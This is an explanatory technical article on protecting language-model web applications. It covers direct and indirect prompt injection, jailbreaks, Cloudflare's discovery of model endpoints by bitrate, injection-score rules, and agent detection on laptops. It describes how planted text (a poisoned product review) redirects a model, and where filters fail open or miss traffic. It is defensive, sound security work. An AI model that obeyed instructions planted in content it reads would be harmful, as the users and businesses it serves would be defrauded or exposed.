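# Protecting AI-powered web applications from prompt injection and jailbreaks: endpoint discovery and runtime filtering

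## How applications built on language models are attacked, and where a filter can stand

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Many companies now use these models in the chat windows, search boxes and help desks of their websites. Users can sometimes steer the model away from what the site's owner intended, and its replies can then be harmful or reveal private information. Security companies sell runtime filters, which inspect text going into or out of the model while the application is in use, and log or block what looks dangerous. Much of this filtering targets prompt injection, in which text gets the model to act on instructions that the application's owner never gave. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks to language model applications since 2023 (Damianakis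 and Psounis, *SoK*, 2026).

### From the browser to the model and back

For example, a customer of an online lamp shop types to its customer-service chatbot that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Her browser sends the message, often with the earlier turns of the conversation, in a web request. The request first reaches a reverse proxy, a server that receives all traffic for the site, may inspect it, and passes it to the shop's own servers. The proxy often runs a web application firewall (WAF), software that uses rules to allow, log, challenge or block requests.

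Next, the application server checks who the customer is and assembles the text that the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only lamps, and never refund more than the customer paid. It then adds the results of searching the shop's knowledge base for this question, such as the returns policy and three product reviews, and puts the customer's message last. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot with these same parts and attributes its weakness to how they are combined. The model receives everything as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and has no mechanism for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content.

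The server sends the assembled text to the model, often over the network to another company. The model may answer at once, or it may produce a tool call, a structured request that the server run some function, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The server runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends it all to the model again. One question can set off several such rounds before the server sends a reply to the browser, but the reverse proxy between them handles only one request and one response.

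### What can go wrong, and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the customer, who types text meant to make the model disregard the developer's instructions, for instance to get a refund that the policy forbids or to read the system prompt. The shop bears the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites work in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover a system prompt and to keep secrets out of it.

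An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without contacting the chatbot. For example, the attacker posts a lamp review that contains instructions for the model. When a customer asks about that lamp weeks later, the search returns the review and the model reads the instructions. The model may then give her a fraudster's telephone number or send her order details where the attacker can collect them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) describes this class of attack and demonstrates it against Microsoft's Bing chat. NIST notes that the victim is often the user. There may be many victims, since one poisoned document affects everyone whose question retrieves it.

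A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who uses the lamp shop's chatbot to get a recipe for poison is attacking the model's safety training, not the shop's refund policy. The people in danger are outside the conversation, though the attack also embarrasses the shop.

Researchers disagree about where jailbreaks end and injection begins. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by attacker and victim. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in an injection an outsider works against the user. This leaves no obvious place for a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a forbidden refund. Damianakis and Psounis define injection by its mechanism, as text that overrides an application's or user's instructions, and a jailbreak by its target. Under these definitions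 the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules, while a request for forbidden content can be a jailbreak alone if the model has no system prompt to override. Defining injection by mechanism is more useful for filters, because injections and jailbreaks can look different. A plain request for a poison recipe contains no counter-instruction to detect, and a planted order to praise a rival's products contains nothing harmful.

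Personal data (often called PII, for personally identifiable information) is information that identifies a person, such as a name, telephone number or card number. It can leak through what a user sends to the model or through what the model returns. A customer might paste her card number into the chat, which sends it to the model's provider and into the logs, or a reply to one customer might contain another's address. These leaks harm the person the data describes, and they can happen without an attack, for example when a document search doesn't check what the user is allowed to read. Natanzi and Tang argue that an evaluation must specify whether data leaks from the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the current conversation, the document store or the logs. A defence against leaks of memorised training data doesn't stop a search from returning files the customer has no right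 to read.

Toxic output, meaning abusive or hateful text, can also come from an attacker's provocation or a malfunction. It first hurts the customer who reads it, then the shop whose name is on the chat window.

### Why rules that catch SQL injection fail on prose

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, compared it to SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language web applications use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, a careless application inserts it directly into a query, and the database executes it as a command. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends preventing this with parameterised queries. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for the user's text, as in `SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`, and passes the text separately. Because the commands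 are already fixed, the database treats the text only as a value. If an attacker enters SQL, the database searches for a user whose name is literally that string.

Pattern matching is a decent second line of defence against SQL injection. The attack has to work as SQL, so it tends to contain quotation marks, operators and keywords that seldom occur together in a name or an order number. Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, tested ModSecurity, a widely used WAF, with the Core Rule Set, a free collection of generic attack-detection rules. With the rules at their default level, which is meant to limit false alarms, the WAF missed 109 of 901 SQL injection inputs produced by an automated scanner, a detection rate of 87.9%. A site that relied on the WAF alone would therefore still be exposed, much more so than one that used parameterised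 queries throughout.

Malicious prompts have no comparable signature. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of fifty tokens. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the rest still include more paraphrases of any instruction than a blocklist could hold. Attackers can also change the language, script or word boundaries while keeping the meaning, which is why Natanzi and Tang call word-matching filters fragile on their own. Pattern rules can also flag legitimate text. Notes on OWASP's wiki record many false positives for one of the Core Rule Set's SQL rules in natural text, which makes up most of what a chat window contains.

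Better patterns would not close the gap. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, but natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that structure solved SQL injection, not better recognition of malicious queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's cyber security agency warns that prompt injection may never get such a fix and calls the comparison between the two dangerous.

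Model developers have tried to supply the missing boundary by training. Their documents rank the channels that a model reads, with the provider's and developer's instructions above the user's message, and retrieved documents, web pages and tool results at the bottom with no authority. Training makes a model more likely to follow this ranking but cannot guarantee it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, compares how models act on a page during a task with how they answer when asked only whether the page contains an attack. In 74% of the cases where one of the fifteen models tested followed an injection, the same model flagged that injection when asked separately. This is a good argument for filters, because a separate check can catch attacks that a model would obey while doing a task.

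### Four places for a filter

A filter can stand at four natural positions in the lamp shop's data flow. One is the cloud model service, a platform on which the shop rents access to a model and can switch on filters for each call. Another is the model provider, the company that runs the model itself.

| Position | Text available to the filter | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge (reverse proxy) | The customer's request and the final reply, with network address and browser details | System prompt, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results |
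| Application code | Every piece of text separately, with its origin and the customer's identity | Traffic to the shop's other applications |
| Cloud model service | The assembled prompt and the model's output, on every round | Network details; the origin of each passage, unless the application labels it |
| Inside the model provider | The same text, plus the model's internal activity | Business rules that the system prompt leaves out; usually the customer's identity |

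A filter at the edge can cover an application without requiring a rewrite. *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) places Cloudflare's product there. But an edge filter can miss an attack like the malicious lamp review. The review passed through the reverse proxy only when the attacker posted it, as an ordinary form submission to a page with no model behind it. When the search later feeds the review to the model, the text moves between the shop's own machines without passing through the edge filter. At best, the filter catches the effect in the model's reply.

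Application code is the most flexible position for a filter. The developer can check each review before it joins the prompt, and each tool call before the server executes it. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* describes both arrangements. A site on Akamai's edge network links the filter to its existing security settings, while an application hosted elsewhere calls the filter through a programming interface. However, developers must write those calls into every application and send the right text. Eurostar's support chatbot properly validated only the most recent messages, so a user could alter older ones to carry an attack, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. Eurostar says customer data was never at risk.

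Filters closer to the model receive the prompt in its final form, and the provider can also use detectors that read the model's internal activations instead of its words. A filter on input alone misses what the search retrieves, and a filter on the final reply acts after the model has processed the attack, by which time the refund may have gone out. Ahmed and colleagues combined a screen on the user's input, a step that ranks sources as the server assembles the prompt, and an audit of the output. On 5,080 prepared samples, some harmless and some hostile, the combination cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their goal) from 71.4% to 11.3%, which was 27.3 percentage points better than the best single-stage defence.

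### Counting a detector's errors

A runtime filter usually contains several detectors, each checking text for one kind of problem. In an invented example, the lamp shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a day, 100 of them hostile, and an injection detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
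| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hostile texts that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Both figures look respectable. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hostile:

precision = hostile texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged = 90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

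More than two in three alarms are false because harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is *dh* ÷ (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *h* the hostile share of the traffic. The same detector would reach a precision of 98% on a test set that is half attacks, and 4% on a site where one message in a thousand is hostile. Buyers can therefore learn very little from a vendor's precision figure unless they also know what share of the test messages were attacks.

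Most detectors produce a score, and the filter acts when that score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. Suppose a higher threshold leaves 70 hostile and 30 harmless messages flagged. Precision rises to 70%, but 30 attacks now get through instead of 10. Real detectors also trade missed attacks against false alarms. Among the models that *BrowseSafe++* compares, those with higher F1, a measure that combines detection rate and precision, generally also had higher false-positive rates, and strong detectors still rejected many harmless pages. The three-stage defence of Ahmed and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which at the lamp shop would mean about 475 harmless messages flagged every day. An operator might accept that many log entries but may be less willing to block that many customers, so it can make sense to log at a low threshold and block only at a high one.

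## Finding language-model endpoints: Cloudflare's traffic analysis

Cloudflare's filter scans prompts only at web addresses labelled `cf-llm`, so a chatbot without the label gets no protection, however accurate the filter's detectors are. Cloudflare applies the label to the language-model endpoints it discovers, and customers can label others by hand, following the steps in *Get started with AI Security for Apps*. Cloudflare's *Endpoint labeling service* defines these endpoints as addresses where a language model produces all or part of the response. This includes services that a model only partly powers, such as a search box that uses a model to rephrase queries.

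### Why a company may not know where its models are

Unlike the lamp shop, which has one chatbot at a known address, a company with hundreds of applications may have no list of its model endpoints, because individual teams add model features and switch providers without telling the security department. Rick Radinger, a systems architect at Newfold Digital, which operates the web hosts Bluehost and HostGator, told Cloudflare that most of its teams were adding their own safeguards and that the pace would inevitably leave gaps. Many model features also look nothing like chat. Cloudflare's examples are product search, property valuation and recommendations. Someone browsing a site would have no reason to suspect that a model produced a price estimate.

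A company can find some language-model endpoints by checking its logs for calls to OpenAI or Anthropic, but this misses teams that run downloaded models on their own servers. According to Wiz's *Securing the AI Edge*, 88% of organisations run self-hosted models, and 79% expose AI workloads that can access sensitive data or interfaces without safeguards. Wiz sells a tool for finding these systems and doesn't explain how it chose the organisations, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

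The problem of undiscovered systems is older than language models. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a review of 107 studies of "shadow IT", the technology that staff adopt without approval. The review concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much of it they have. The paper also cites a study that followed 27 such systems after their discovery. Companies phased out some, replaced others and brought the rest under management, which they could not have done without finding the systems first.

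### From URL patterns to bitrate

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for roughly 20% of the web, so its engineers could look for language models by comparing responses across many sites. Cloudflare (2025) described the method in March 2025, when it opened a test version of the product under the name Firewall for AI.

Cloudflare's engineers first searched request logs from the whole network for URL paths ending in `/chat/completions`, which OpenAI, Perplexity and Mistral all use to start a chat. They found only a few matches, probably because Cloudflare's proxy sits between visitors and the website. A visitor's browser sends its request to a path the website chooses, such as `/support/ask`, and the website's server then calls the model provider over a separate connection.

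Cloudflare's second signal was server-sent events, a format in which the server keeps a connection open and sends each piece of a reply as soon as it is ready. Chatbots use it to make answers appear word by word. The server declares the format as `text/event-stream` in a response header, which is easy to match. Checking for this header found more endpoints but still missed most applications, which exchange data as JSON, a text format for structured data that almost any web application might send.

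The engineers therefore measured how long the origin server (the site's own server behind the proxy) took to respond, comparing endpoints they had already identified as using a model with all the rest. Most of the language-model endpoints took more than one second, and most of the others took less. Response size alone was of little use because model replies largely overlapped in size with other traffic, although the engineers had thought that providers' output limits might make them noticeably small.

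Dividing size by time gave a clearer separation:

effective bitrate = response size ÷ response duration

For example, a chatbot that takes 6 seconds to return 1.8 KB of text has a bitrate of 0.3 KB/s. A 3 MB sales report might also take 6 seconds, but its bitrate is 500 KB/s. Cloudflare found that 80% of language-model endpoints had bitrates below 4 KB/s.

When the engineers applied this limit to all traffic, about 3% of origin responses fell below it, far more than they thought language models could account for. The matches included many GraphQL endpoints (GraphQL is a query language that lets a browser request exactly the data fields it needs), heartbeats and health checks (which devices use to report that they are still running), and generators of QR codes, one-time passwords and invoices. Some of these respond quickly but have a low bitrate because they send so little data. For example,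 a 50-byte heartbeat reply that arrives in 50 milliseconds has a bitrate of only 1 KB/s.

To remove such matches, the engineers looked at how much the size of each endpoint's responses varied over time. An invoice generator fills in the same template each time, while a chatbot may answer one question with a sentence and the next with a page. After excluding the known false patterns and the endpoints with little variation, the engineers had roughly 30,000 endpoints left, which received the `cf-llm` label.

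### How much a low bitrate proves

Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 comes from a model. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 would come from models, and if 80% of those are slow, there would be 80 slow responses from models. Slow responses of every kind make up 3% of the total, or 3,000.

share of slow responses that come from models = 80 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2.7%

The calculation is only illustrative. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and Cloudflare's 80% counts endpoints while its 3% counts responses, so a few very busy endpoints could change the result a lot. But because language-model endpoints are rare, most matches are false, even though the bitrate test raises their share from 0.1% of all endpoints to 2.7% of matches. To raise that share to one half, the later steps would have to discard 2,840 of the 2,920 false matches without losing any of the 80 true ones.

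Cloudflare calls the final result satisfying but gives no detection rate or precision for it. The 80% figure also describes endpoints that the engineers had already identified. If they found those endpoints by path and event stream, as the order of the account suggests, the sample leans towards ordinary chat applications, and models behind search boxes and valuation tools may behave differently. Measuring the method properly would require a group of sites whose owners had disclosed every model they run, including the ones with few visitors.

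It makes sense to accept lower precision when discovering endpoints than when blocking customers' messages. An owner can remove a mislabeled invoice generator from the list of candidates in seconds, but a language-model endpoint missing from the list stays unprotected until somebody notices.

### Discovery in 2026

By February 2026, bitrate was one of many signals Cloudflare used to find language-model endpoints. Its product brief *AI Security for Apps* mentions hundreds of heuristics but names only path signatures, destination paths, server-sent events and response bitrate. The rest are proprietary, so outsiders can no longer reconstruct the whole method.

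In March 2026 Cloudflare made discovery free on all its plans. On the Free plan, it starts when the customer first opens the Discovery page; on paid plans, it runs repeatedly in the background. According to the August 2026 documentation for Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, scanning prompts still requires a paid add-on to the Enterprise plan. The owner of a small site may therefore discover an exposed model but need another way to protect it.

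Cloudflare also says it needs enough valid traffic to identify an endpoint confidently. Its *Manage operations* sets the minimum for endpoint discovery in general at 500 requests within ten days. Those requests must get successful responses and not come directly from Workers, Cloudflare's platform for running customers' code. The instructions for AI Security for Apps send customers to the same list of discovered endpoints, so the same minimum probably applies to language-model endpoints. *Discovery* explains that the system samples the traffic passing through the proxy and groups addresses that differ only in a variable part, such as a customer number. Grouping should help Cloudflare find the endpoint of a chatbot that puts a new conversation number in every address, since the traffic would otherwise be spread over hundreds of addresses with one or two requests each.

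### Which endpoints discovery is likely to miss

A help desk chatbot that receives 40 questions a day gets 400 in ten days, too few to reach the minimum. A busier chatbot eventually passes the minimum, but attackers can reach the chatbot as soon as it goes live. Forgotten trials and tools for a few business partners also tend to get little traffic, and they are the endpoints a security team is least likely to know about. Cloudflare puts a warning label on endpoints that have received no traffic for 32 days, but only if somebody has already saved them.

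Other gaps can be inferred from the method Cloudflare published in 2025, though the newer heuristics may close some of them. The bitrate test could miss a fast model, but at about four characters per token, the model would have to write some 1,000 tokens a second to exceed 4 KB/s with plain text. Large responses are a more common way to exceed that threshold. For example, a shop search that uses a model to reorder its results might return 60 KB of product data in 1.5 seconds, or 40 KB/s.

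The variance filter could also discard real models. A model that sorts complaints into "refund" and "repair" returns almost the same number of bytes every time, as an invoice generator does. So does a valuation tool that returns a single price, and property valuation is one of Cloudflare's own examples of a model without a chat window. Filtering out known false matches might also remove a model behind a GraphQL address.

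Cached answers create a similar problem. If the shop's server stores its replies to common questions, it can return them in milliseconds and the endpoint looks fast. If the proxy stores the replies, the origin server sends no response for Cloudflare to time.

Finally, Cloudflare can analyse only the traffic that passes through its proxy. A developer may publish a chatbot at an address that leads straight to the server, or write a page whose code calls the model provider directly from the visitor's browser. Adding the label by hand wouldn't help, since a filter at the proxy has no request to inspect. The company running the application would first have to route the traffic through the proxy.

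### Cloud accounts and source code

A company can also find endpoints by searching its own cloud accounts. Wiz's product does this and maps AI workloads to the servers, identities, data stores and code behind them. It works from configuration, so it can find a model that has never received traffic. Wiz gives the example of a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, that nobody had listed. The security team could trace it through domain records and load balancers to see whether outsiders can reach it. An integration with Cloudflare then shows which of the exposed endpoints Cloudflare protects.

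The map also links each chatbot to the data it draws on, which traffic at the reverse proxy doesn't reveal. However, a cloud inventory presumably covers only the accounts the company has connected to it, so it would miss an account that a team opened on its own with a credit card.

Searching the company's code repositories for model libraries and providers' addresses can reveal a planned chatbot before launch. The search also produces false matches, since a repository may hold an abandoned experiment, and the code alone often doesn't show whether the program is running or who can reach it. A sensible order would be to compile candidates from code and cloud accounts, check which are public, and compare those with Cloudflare's list.

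### Unapproved agents on employees' computers

Some models used in a company have no public address. Employees run agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out, on their own laptops and with their own access rights. The main risks are that company data goes to unknown providers or that a model runs commands on a machine that holds many passwords. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. A software inventory can miss agents because it lists installed products, and an agent can be a script of a few dozen lines that appears only as "Python".

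In November 2026 Canale and Soulis tested whether a detector on the laptop could find such agents. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if the programs behave identically and differ only in identity, such as the service they contact. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both twins the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

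Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore starts by identifying which connections go to model services. It compares each connection on a Windows computer with a catalogue of 184 entries for these services, using address ranges that providers publish and the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of which names belong to which network addresses. It then checks whether the program that made the connection is also running a shell, which software uses to issue commands. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or block anything, but it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge.

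The test compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted real model services with an invalid key, so no model ever answered. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts against ordinary services. Every program ran five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator, all on one laptop. The table gives the standard-user results and counts a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most runs.

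| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Script interpreter with a secure web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Any program with a secure web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as the argument predicts, but they also flagged a routine package installation. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and when run as administrator it detected 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of these cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 74% to 100%. More than half of the test programs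 were agents, whereas the researchers' laptop normally ran about 350 processes, presumably very few of them agents.

Timing is the larger weakness, because Agent Detector scanned each agent within seconds of its start but would scan only once an hour in a company. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated sites, so the program can recognise them only while the DNS cache holds the provider's name. In a separate experiment with four such providers, it could no longer attribute any connection after 295 seconds, although all the agents stayed connected. It detected another agent, which connected only intermittently, in 15 of 40 scans at random times. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue.

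The twin argument also applies to Cloudflare's method. Canale and Soulis name timing and volume, which the two behavioural rules ignored, as features that a better behavioural detector might use. Bitrate is such a feature, and it can distinguish a chatbot from a sales report. But a method based on the speed, size and variation of replies can't distinguish a chatbot from any other endpoint whose replies match on all three. Cloudflare also can't check which provider the shop's server calls, because that connection doesn't pass through the reverse proxy.

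### Recognising models in encrypted traffic

A company could try to monitor that second connection from its own network. The connection is encrypted, but the size, direction and timing of its packets remain visible. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer can infer from these. They recorded 60,000 interactions by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, then trained a classifier on 168 statistics of the traffic. The classifier identified the model with a balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rates for the ten models) of 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, such as code generation or summarisation, 76.7% of the time.

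These results don't carry over to discovery. Every recording came from one of ten known models, and the classifier had trained on labelled examples of each. It never had to distinguish a model from a slow database or a payment service, which is the hard part of finding an unknown endpoint. The ten models also ran on the researchers' own server, not on a commercial provider's busy, shared machines. Canale and Soulis add that traffic analysis needs a recording point on the network path, and that it yields a probability without identifying the program or person responsible. Traffic analysis also raises a privacy problem for employers who use it, because the packets that identify the model can also reveal the subject of the conversation.

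## From request to block: Cloudflare's filtering pipeline

Once an endpoint has the `cf-llm` label, Cloudflare's detectors check the prompts sent to it, even if the owner has written no rules for acting on the results. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, a request reaches the nearest Cloudflare data centre, where the service extracts the prompt and passes it to several detectors. The detectors send their results to the web application firewall (WAF), which applies its rules to determine whether the request continues to the site's server.

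A property-valuation tool makes a simple case to follow. Suppose an estate agent's website sends this request to `/api/valuation` when a homeowner asks for an estimate:

```json
{
  "customer_name": "Maria Lopez",
  "customer_email": "maria@example.com",
  "property_description": "Three-bedroom terraced house with a new roof and a small garden"
}
```

The agent's server gives the model only the description, and uses the name and email address to send the homeowner a copy of the estimate. An attacker would put an injection in the description, perhaps to get an inflated valuation to show a lender.

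### Finding the prompt in the request

Developers can name and nest JSON fields however they like, but Cloudflare recognises the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other model providers. It uses JSONPath, a notation for locating values inside a JSON document, to describe where the prompt is. The path for OpenAI's chat format is `$.messages[*].content`, where `$` stands for the whole document and `[*]` for every item in a list, so it selects the text of every message. The valuation tool's prompt is at `$.property_description`, a name its developers made up, so no standard pattern matches it.

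When no pattern matches, Cloudflare runs the detectors on the entire request body. This avoids missing an attack, but the detectors then also read text that never reaches the model. Here, the personal data detector would find the homeowner's email address. Every customer must give one, so a rule that blocks personal data would reject every valuation request. *Retest, Compare & Custom Extraction*, an exercise from a training workshop on the product, describes the same problem in a request that contains a harmless shopping question and a `customer_email` field.

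In March 2026 Cloudflare announced that customers would soon be able to enter their own JSONPath. The workshop exercise treats this feature as available only on some accounts, which weakly suggests that the release has begun. If the feature is unavailable, the operator can leave personal data out of the blocking rules for that endpoint, or the developers can switch to a format that Cloudflare recognises. A custom path needs upkeep. If the developers later add a `renovation_notes` field and pass it to the model, a filter that reads only `$.property_description` will miss any attack placed there.

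### Running the detectors in parallel

*Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (Radwan and Deschamps, 2025) describes a Worker, a small program on Cloudflare's network, that calls all the detectors at once instead of one after another. If three detectors took 50, 120 and 300 milliseconds, the check would take about 300 milliseconds instead of 470. Cloudflare could then add a fourth detector without lengthening the check, as long as it took no more than 300 milliseconds.

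The detectors write their results into fields that WAF rules can use. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists these fields. The table gives invented results for the valuation request and leaves out the prefix `cf.llm.prompt.`, which all the field names share.

| Field | Meaning | Description scanned | Whole body scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pii_detected` | Whether the text contains personal data | False | True |
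| `pii_categories` | Kinds of personal data found | None | `EMAIL_ADDRESS` |
| `unsafe_topic_detected` | Whether the text touches on an unsafe topic | False | False |
| `injection_score` | Likelihood of prompt injection | 91 | 88 |
| `token_count` | Estimated length in tokens | 14 | 50 |

Other fields name the unsafe topics and score the prompt against topics that the customer has defined, such as competitors' products.

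### The injection score and the rule

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* divides the score into three bands, and a special value marks requests without a score.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–19 | High likelihood of prompt injection |
| 20–49 | Moderate likelihood |
| 50–99 | Low likelihood |
| 100 | Cloudflare did not score the request |

Low scores indicate dangerous requests, so raising the threshold blocks more requests. Cloudflare calls a threshold of 50 strict, 30 moderate and 20 conservative. The score is not a percentage, and Cloudflare publishes no detection or false-positive rates for these thresholds, so an operator can't tell from the documentation how many attacks a threshold of 20 would stop.

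For the valuation tool, a conservative rule would be:

`cf.llm.prompt.injection_score lt 20 and http.request.uri.path eq "/api/valuation"`

Here `lt` means "less than" and `eq` means "equals". The site operator attaches an action to the rule, such as logging the request, blocking it, or sending a challenge that the visitor must pass before continuing. Cloudflare suggests a challenge for scores below 40, where a block would turn away more legitimate users.

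A block can break the page if the developers haven't planned for it. The script in the homeowner's browser is written to parse JSON, but Cloudflare's standard block page is HTML. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* recommends returning a short JSON message instead, which the script can display as an ordinary reply asking the user to rephrase. The script should also have a fallback message for any response it can't parse.

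### Choosing a threshold

Cloudflare advises operators to start with a rule that only logs requests scoring below, say, 40, and to read what it catches. Some will be harmless. For example, a homeowner might correct a mistake by asking the tool to disregard her previous description because the house has four bedrooms, and her request would look a little like an injection. The operator lowers the threshold, perhaps to 25, if the rule catches many such requests, or raises it, perhaps to 50, if attacks are getting through. Once the results look right, the operator changes the action to Block.

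This requires reading the prompts, but Cloudflare normally records only the detectors' results. Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode* describes a log mode in which three ready-made rules match requests with personal data, an unsafe topic or a suspected injection, and save the whole request body. Cloudflare encrypts the saved text so that only someone with the customer's private key can read it, a sensible precaution when a logged valuation request includes a name and an email address. The three rules are too crude for long-term blocking. They don't use the exact score or the kind of personal data, so they can't treat a card number differently from an email address. Operators use them to choose thresholds, then write their own rules for production.

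The procedure is better at revealing false alarms than missed attacks. An attack that scores 75 matches neither the operator's rule nor, presumably, the one in log mode, so its text isn't saved. Cloudflare's analytics still show the score but don't distinguish the attack from thousands of harmless requests. To estimate the detection rate, the operator has to send known attacks through the filter or read a sample of prompts from the application's own logs.

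### Adding bot scores and rate limits

An operator can also combine the injection score with other information Cloudflare has about a request. One of Cloudflare's examples blocks a request only if the injection score is below 30 and the bot score is below 20. A low bot score suggests that a program, rather than a person, sent the request. Another example adds the condition that the request comes from outside the United States. Cloudflare says combining them significantly reduces false positives, but gives no figures.

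Adding a condition to a rule with "and" can only reduce the number of requests it blocks, and some of the requests it then lets through may be attacks. If a rule also requires a bot-like sender, it won't block a person who types an injection into an ordinary browser, however bad the injection score is. It therefore makes sense to block requests with the lowest injection scores regardless of sender, and to use the bot score only for requests in the middle band.

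Rate limits work on a series of requests. An operator could block a visitor for an hour if they send five requests scoring below 50 within ten minutes. This would slow down someone who keeps rewording an attack until one version passes. Cloudflare's *Token counting* suggests a similar rate limit on large prompts, and a rule that blocks any prompt over an estimated 4,000 tokens. A description of a house is rarely that long, so the estate agent could set that maximum far lower.

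### When a request has no score

The WAF can't apply rules that use the detectors' results until it has those results, so a slow detector could hold up every request to a labelled endpoint. To limit the delay, Cloudflare in 2025 gave each analysis two seconds. When the time ran out, the filter continued with whatever results it had, as Radwan and Deschamps explained.

Cloudflare's reference page *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* lists 100 as the value for a request that Cloudflare did not score. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore fails open, meaning that it lets unscored requests through as if the detector had considered them safe. Cloudflare doesn't specify which value a request gets when the injection detector times out, but 100 is the only documented value for a missing score, so a timeout most likely has the same effect.

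It is unclear whether the two-second limit still applies. The reference architecture still has the detectors running in parallel, but neither it nor the March 2026 announcement mentions the limit or its removal.

An operator could add a second rule that matches a score of exactly 100 on the valuation endpoint. If that rule blocks, the endpoint fails closed, so a fault in the detector also takes the valuation tool offline. Protecting a price estimate probably doesn't justify an outage, so the rule can log the request instead. Blocking may make sense for a chatbot that can issue refunds, since turning customers away for a few minutes may be cheaper than paying an attacker. Limiting prompt length would also help, because models generally take longer to process longer texts.

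### What the filter doesn't scan

As of August 2026, Cloudflare scans only incoming requests, only at labelled endpoints, and only if the request declares its content to be JSON. If the valuation tool also accepted a surveyor's report as a PDF, the detectors wouldn't read it. An endpoint that needs only JSON should refuse everything else, so that attackers can't bypass the filter by changing the format.

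The scan also doesn't cover the model's replies, so it can't stop one that reveals the system prompt. Radwan and Deschamps listed response handling as a major part of their plans in 2025. Another Cloudflare tool logs sensitive data in responses, and AI Gateway, which handles an application's calls to its model provider, can show the responses themselves.

Some chatbots on a protected site bypass the proxy. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 chatbot plugins, which website owners can install without programming. Ten of them send the visitor's messages from the browser to the plugin company's servers. These ten accounted for 6,883 of the 10,417 websites in the study.

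### Checking every message: the Eurostar chatbot

A valuation takes one request, but a chatbot needs the earlier messages to interpret the latest one. Many applications keep this history in the browser and send all of it with each request, so a visitor can edit it. Eurostar, the Channel Tunnel train operator, had a chatbot that worked this way. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, tested it under Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme and published its findings in December 2025.

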